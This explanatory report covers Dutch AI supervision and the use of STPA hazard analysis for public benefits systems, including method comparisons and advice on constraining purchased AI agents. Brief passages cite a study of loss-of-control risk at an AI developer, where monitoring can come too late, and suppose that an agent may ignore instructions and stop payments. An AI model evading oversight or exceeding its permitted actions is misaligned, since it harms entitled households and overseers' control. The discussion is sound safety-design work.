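The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) has been the coordinating supervisor for algorithms since January 2023 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). A new department within the AP was to analyse risks across sectors and bring other supervisors together. When Segeren and colleagues studied Dutch social security, the coordinating supervisor had no formal powers of its own and had to rely on informal relations and the powers of others.

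Measured against the four conditions, the department had a goal and could build a model of the risks, but it could observe only as far as others shared information, and it could barely act. For example, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the sixth edition of its regular risk report, describes the rapid spread of AI in recruitment but doesn't oblige employers to change anything.

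In an earlier letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government stressed that the AP could already intervene under data protection law if an algorithm processed personal data unlawfully, unfairly or without transparency. For example, if the coordinating department learned that a municipality was stopping benefits based on outdated income figures, it could warn the municipality and pass the case to colleagues who enforce data protection law. Those colleagues would probably have weaker grounds to intervene if the figures were correct but caseworkers had too little time to check the flags.

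The government wants to give the AP much more power. Its plan of 20 April 2026, published as Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), divides supervision of the AI Act among ten authorities. The AP would supervise most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including public benefits, as well as nearly all the banned practices. It would share the coordinating role with the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure. Within the AP, AI supervision would be separate from data protection, with its own board member, who would have to agree to decisions about the AI Act.

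The AP gets these powers only once a Dutch implementing act is in force. The government still had to process a public consultation, find the money, obtain advice from the Council of State and take the bill through both houses of parliament. The financial markets authority (AFM) delivered its assessment of whether the draft was workable, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), on 11 June 2026. The government accepted that the act would probably be late, but pointed out that the AI Act's obligations apply directly in any case. If the Dutch act isn't ready by December 2027, a benefits office will have to report serious incidents to a supervisor that can't yet use the powers the AI Act prescribes.

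An advantage of having ten authorities is that a hospital or bank will deal with a supervisor that it already knows and that understands its sector. But members of the D66 party in the Tweede Kamer noted that the plan depends heavily on cooperation and shared knowledge. It could repeat the problem of the three signatures in the benefits office. If a family loses its income because a model used outdated data, the case concerns both data protection and the AI Act, and each side of the AP might assume that the other is handling it. It would help to have a rule that whoever receives a complaint remains responsible for it until someone else accepts it in writing.

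## How well the method works and where it is disputed

A hazard analysis takes staff time that an office could spend checking claims, so it has to achieve something that quicker methods don't. Analysts might find more of the relevant hazards, and the office might then design a better system, such as one that keeps paying until a caseworker has seen proof. Most importantly, fewer households might lose money they are owed. Researchers have mostly tested whether analysts find more hazards, because they can count hazards in an afternoon but would need years to count prevented losses. However, a long list of hazards is of little use if most are trivial or nobody acts on them.

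### Comparisons with older methods

The usual alternatives to STPA are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, analysts ask how each component could fail and work upwards to the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the three methods with 21 students in Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group applied each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. They had two hours of training and two hours of work per method, and each group agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

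| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA in 23 per cent more time. The groups using STPA needed nearly the full two hours, so they might have found more if they had had longer. The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, so they describe only how the requirements the students found were divided between the methods, not how many all three methods missed. The researchers sorted the requirements into types partly using a list from Leveson's book, which may favour her method. The results come from nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis.

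Experienced analysts found a smaller difference between the methods. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues had one analyst apply FMEA and another apply STPA to a system that brakes a car before a collision. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21, with 13 in common. Both found software hazards, although some of STPA's supporters say that older methods such as FMEA can't. The STPA analysis gave more detailed causes, especially for communication faults between components. The researchers judged that the two methods took about the same time but did not measure it precisely. Because only one analyst used each method, they couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five in research.

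Other comparisons mostly favour STPA, though seldom as the only method. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises several. Two favoured STPA for autonomous ships. A third found it better than another method for mobile robots but still recommended both, and a study of automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods it tried. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favoured STPA over functional hazard analysis for systems with a lot of interacting software. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, FMEA and STPA focus on different aspects of risk and can lead to different remedies.

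These studies give a public body reason to expect that STPA will find hazards at least as well as the older methods, and that using a second method will find some more. They don't show how large STPA's advantage would be in a benefits office. It may be larger there than in a car, because so much of the harm in a benefits office happens when every component works, but none of the studies tested that.

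### Whether two analysts find the same hazards

An analyst has to decide what counts as a loss, where the system's boundary lies and who is a controller. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They expect that other analysts using the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to make such judgements open to audit.

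The few tests of reliability support the warning. When ergonomics researchers had people repeat an STPA, the results were only weakly to moderately consistent with each other and with a reference analysis. STPA did find more risks than the other two methods in that test. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) noted that little was known about the reliability of systems-based investigation methods, including CAST. Hulme, Stanton and Walker, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared results from CAST and two rival methods with an expert analysis. Results from all three methods agreed only moderately with the expert's, which the researchers considered unsatisfactory. Such tests treat the expert as right, so a participant who notices a real cause that the expert missed loses marks for it.

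*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) also points to low reliability in some of the older methods that hospitals use, so going back to those wouldn't remove the problem.

Using several analysts probably helps. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a test of another systems-based method, individuals did poorly, but their combined results matched an expert analysis significantly better. The benefits office could have two people analyse the same decision separately and then merge their lists.

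The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both people missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of fish caught both times. The same calculation gives about 36 hazards for the car braking system (21 × 22 ÷ 13). The two analysts found 30 between them, so about six would remain. The calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, but some are obscure, so the true number is probably higher. If two caseworkers list 12 and 10 hazards and only three are the same, the estimate is 40, and their combined list of 19 covers less than half.

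### Adapting STPA to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examined whether STPA works for AI without changes. Rismani analysed three systems, and Dobbe and Moon reviewed the results.

| System | Main sources | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| A model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies | A meeting with its developers and a published paper | Death or injury, wasted time, patients' privacy |
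| An algorithm that sets insulin doses, in development in Canada | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | Death or injury, patients' comfort and autonomy, money |
| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Creativity, diversity, reputation |

The four steps worked for all three systems, but each system raised a problem that the usual guidance hardly covers. The sepsis model only gives warnings, so the doctor is formally the controller. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the warnings, the model in effect controls them, even though the software is the same. The insulin algorithm keeps adapting to the patient, so new hazards can appear after the analysis. People can use an image generator for almost anything, and "use of the generator" was too vague a boundary to show who could prevent a given hazard. Rismani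 therefore narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one storyboard.

The researchers turned these lessons into guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which adapt each step of STPA:

1. Analysts consider losses such as privacy and justice as well as death and injury, and draw boundaries around data collection, development and use instead of around the model.
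2. They allow a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another.
3. They look for unsafe actions that result from malfunctions, from poor design or misuse, and from poor coordination between teams.
4. They look for scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards.

The guidelines' worked example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One hazard it lists is that the judge misuses the prediction. By Leveson and Thomas's rules, this is closer to a cause of a hazard, like a distracted operator. An analyst who starts from it may overlook other causes, such as a clerk attaching another defendant's score to the file. A better way to state the hazard would be that the court is detaining someone on the basis of a score that nobody has verified.

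Rismani and colleagues tried the guidelines with students on a graduate course and in workshops, and revised them in response to feedback. They don't report whether people find more hazards with PHASE than with the ordinary STPA handbook. They acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback captures collaboration and social influence poorly, and that a careless analyst can still leave out the social factors. They recommend having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists, so that the results depend less on one person. Carlucci and colleagues cite the paper as one of the first applications of STPA to advanced AI.

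### From hazards found to harm prevented

The studies of Dutch social security, Avola, Rotterdam's fraud model and the childcare benefits scandal all end with hazards, explanations or proposed remedies. None followed a public AI system from hazard analysis through design changes to a count of the losses afterwards. None of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed analyses a benefits system or anything similar. It is reasonable to expect STPA to reduce wrongful denials, but these studies haven't demonstrated that it does.

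Much of the work on public AI also comes from people who advocate the method. Dobbe, for example, co-wrote the PHASE guidelines and the studies of Dutch social security and the childcare benefits scandal. Kroll and colleagues, who also support the method, call validating new governance practices an open research problem. They point out that an accident proves a system was unsafe, but a year without one doesn't prove it was safe.

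Benefits offices could test the method more easily than airlines, because wrongly stopped payments are far more common than plane crashes. In a trial of 20 similar offices, ten chosen at random could carry out an STPA of how they stop payments. Independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample of stopped payments from every office before the analysis and again a year later. Complaints would be a poor measure, because they may rise if the analysis leads an office to write clearer letters about appeals.

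### Setting priorities without probabilities

According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson rejects probabilities as a basis for safety because nobody can know them. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing a thousand valves, but a wrong rule in software fails every time the conditions for it arise, and how often they arise depends on how people use the software. Carlucci and colleagues, for similar reasons, did not calculate the chance that a developer loses control of an advanced AI system. They had no agreed way to break such an accident into steps, no past disaster to count, and no mature test of how readily models behave in ways that could lead to one.

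Risk analysts can answer that a public body with a limited budget has to fix some hazards before others. Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no step for ranking the hazards it finds. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* used STPA on a radiotherapy treatment, and without a ranking step its team picked the scenarios of most interest to the local department. The team admits that the choice was subjective and that other departments can't rely on it.

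FMEA does have a ranking step, in which analysts multiply scores from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. In the study of car brakes, an attacker who impersonates a sensor scored only 15 (5 × 1 × 3), while several software faults scored 80. Sulaman and colleagues themselves say such numbers can be misleading. The attack's score was low because one analyst judged it very unlikely, which readers can't tell from the final number. The radiotherapy review mentioned above found that many teams use the ranking mainly to compare failures qualitatively, so they may not need the numbers to be accurate.

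For common losses in a benefits office, the risk analysts have the better argument, because the office can count how many losses each improvement would have prevented. Suppose it can afford only one improvement this year, and last year's files show that alerting caseworkers to new payslips would have prevented 60 wrongful benefit stops, while clearer letters would have prevented 15. Other things being equal, the office should choose the alerts.

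A third option is to hide the addresses of 200 people in shelters from most staff. Counting doesn't help here because nobody has leaked the addresses so far. If the chance of a leak is one in 100 each year, the office can expect two exposed people a year on average. If it is one in 10,000, the figure is 0.02. The ranking then depends entirely on a guess, and Leveson's objection applies. The office should decide based on how bad a leak would be and how easily it could prevent one.

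### Whether more controls make a system safer

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and failures spread before anyone can stop them. On this view, an extra safeguard can make a system less safe by adding another part that interacts with the rest.

The benefits office could run into this problem if it added a program that resumes payments whenever a payslip arrives. The program would shorten the wait for many families, but it would also restart payments to a household that has moved abroad if an old payslip turns up late.

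According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson replies that added controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. An analyst who compared the new program with every reason for stopping a payment would have found the problem. Eliminating the hazard, which safety engineers prefer anyway, can reduce both risk and complexity. For example, the office could keep paying until a caseworker has finished checking, so that fewer payments need restarting.

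Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson, but her reply depends on people keeping the model of the system up to date. Perrow's warning remains useful to an office that has 40 safeguards but only enough staff to maintain ten. An office also has an advantage over a nuclear plant because it can slow the spread of problems, for instance with the five-day delay before a payment stops. It loses that advantage if its software stops payments within a minute of a register update.

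Kroll and colleagues also ask whether STAMP will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere. Developers specify an AI model largely through examples instead of the step-by-step instructions used for ordinary software, so analysts have no complete set of instructions to examine. The three PHASE case studies suggest that treating the model as a component with uncertain output, and controlling what happens next, partly addresses this problem. The language of losses and hazards may also leave out much of what campaigners and policymakers care about, as the ombudsman's researchers felt about the map of Avola. Kroll and colleagues also fear that the more detailed an analysis is, the more readily people will take it as proof that the system is safe.

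### The argument against "safe general-purpose AI"

A general-purpose model can write letters, summarise files, answer legal questions and produce code. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 96 experts reviewed the risks of such models, mainly from a technical perspective. Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

Part of the dispute is about what safety means. If safety is a property of a whole system in use, designers have to start from a particular use and work out what it requires of the model, but a general-purpose model has no particular use.

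The other part is about complexity. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such limit, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should or must not do. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. Companies that build products on these models are also further from the caseworkers and claimants who know what the work involves. Dobbe would prefer simpler models or other solutions for many safety-critical uses.

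The argument about meaning is sound, but it rules out only a label on the model, not any specific use. The argument about complexity depends on what the model is compared with. Rotterdam's fraud model had only one purpose, yet staff couldn't check its 500 trees and 315 features. A narrow purpose makes constraints easier to write, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the model.

Researchers who apply STPA to general-purpose models avoid the problem by limiting the system they analyse. Rismani and colleagues analysed the production of one storyboard. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a company's use of its own model for internal work and found, for instance, that monitoring can come too late for a correct intervention to work, and that outsiders can't always tell from published documents who is responsible for a safeguard. Both groups in effect accept Dobbe's premise, but their studies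 show that analysts can find hazards in systems built on these models.

Carlucci and colleagues used as sources the safety frameworks that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish for their models. A developer can describe the users, tools and safeguards when only its own staff use a model, but after release it no longer knows most of those details. Even an excellent safety case from the developer could not establish that caseworkers in a particular city have time to check the model's drafts.

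### Buying a general-purpose model or an agent

A public body that buys such a model therefore needs its own safety case for each use, as an NHS trust does for a scribe, and can treat the developer's documents as evidence about one component. It should first check whether a simpler tool would do. Comparing incomes in two registers takes a few lines of ordinary code. Reading a photograph of a crumpled payslip may need a general-purpose model, but the office can limit the model to reading the amount, use ordinary code to compare that amount with the legal threshold, and leave the decision to a caseworker. The office can test the model's readings on 1,000 payslips whose amounts it already knows.

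An agent is harder to contain because it carries out a task in several steps and operates other software. In STPA terms, it is a controller. The office should list every command the agent can give and set a limit on each, as in this hypothetical example.

| Agent's action | Possible hazard | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a household's recorded income | The office calculates benefits from a misread figure | The old figure stays in use until a caseworker confirms the new one |
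| Send a letter | A family receives the wrong deadline for an appeal | The office's own software inserts all dates and legal text |
| Resume a payment | Money goes to the wrong person | The agent can pay only into the account already on file |
| Stop a payment | An entitled household loses its income | The agent has no access to this command |

The payment and case software should enforce these limits. A written instruction not to stop payments is a weaker control because the agent may misinterpret or ignore it.

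The office should also limit how fast the agent works. If the agent processes five files a minute and a caseworker first checks the results after half an hour, it will have processed 150 files by the time she finds a mistake. The office could make the agent pause after every 20 files until someone has checked a sample. Pausing would reduce the time saved, which the office should take into account when it compares the agent with a simpler tool.

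The fourth step of PHASE matters most when the supplier updates the agent. An agent that could only draft letters may now be able to send them or open new kinds of files. The office should block every new command until it has analysed what could go wrong.
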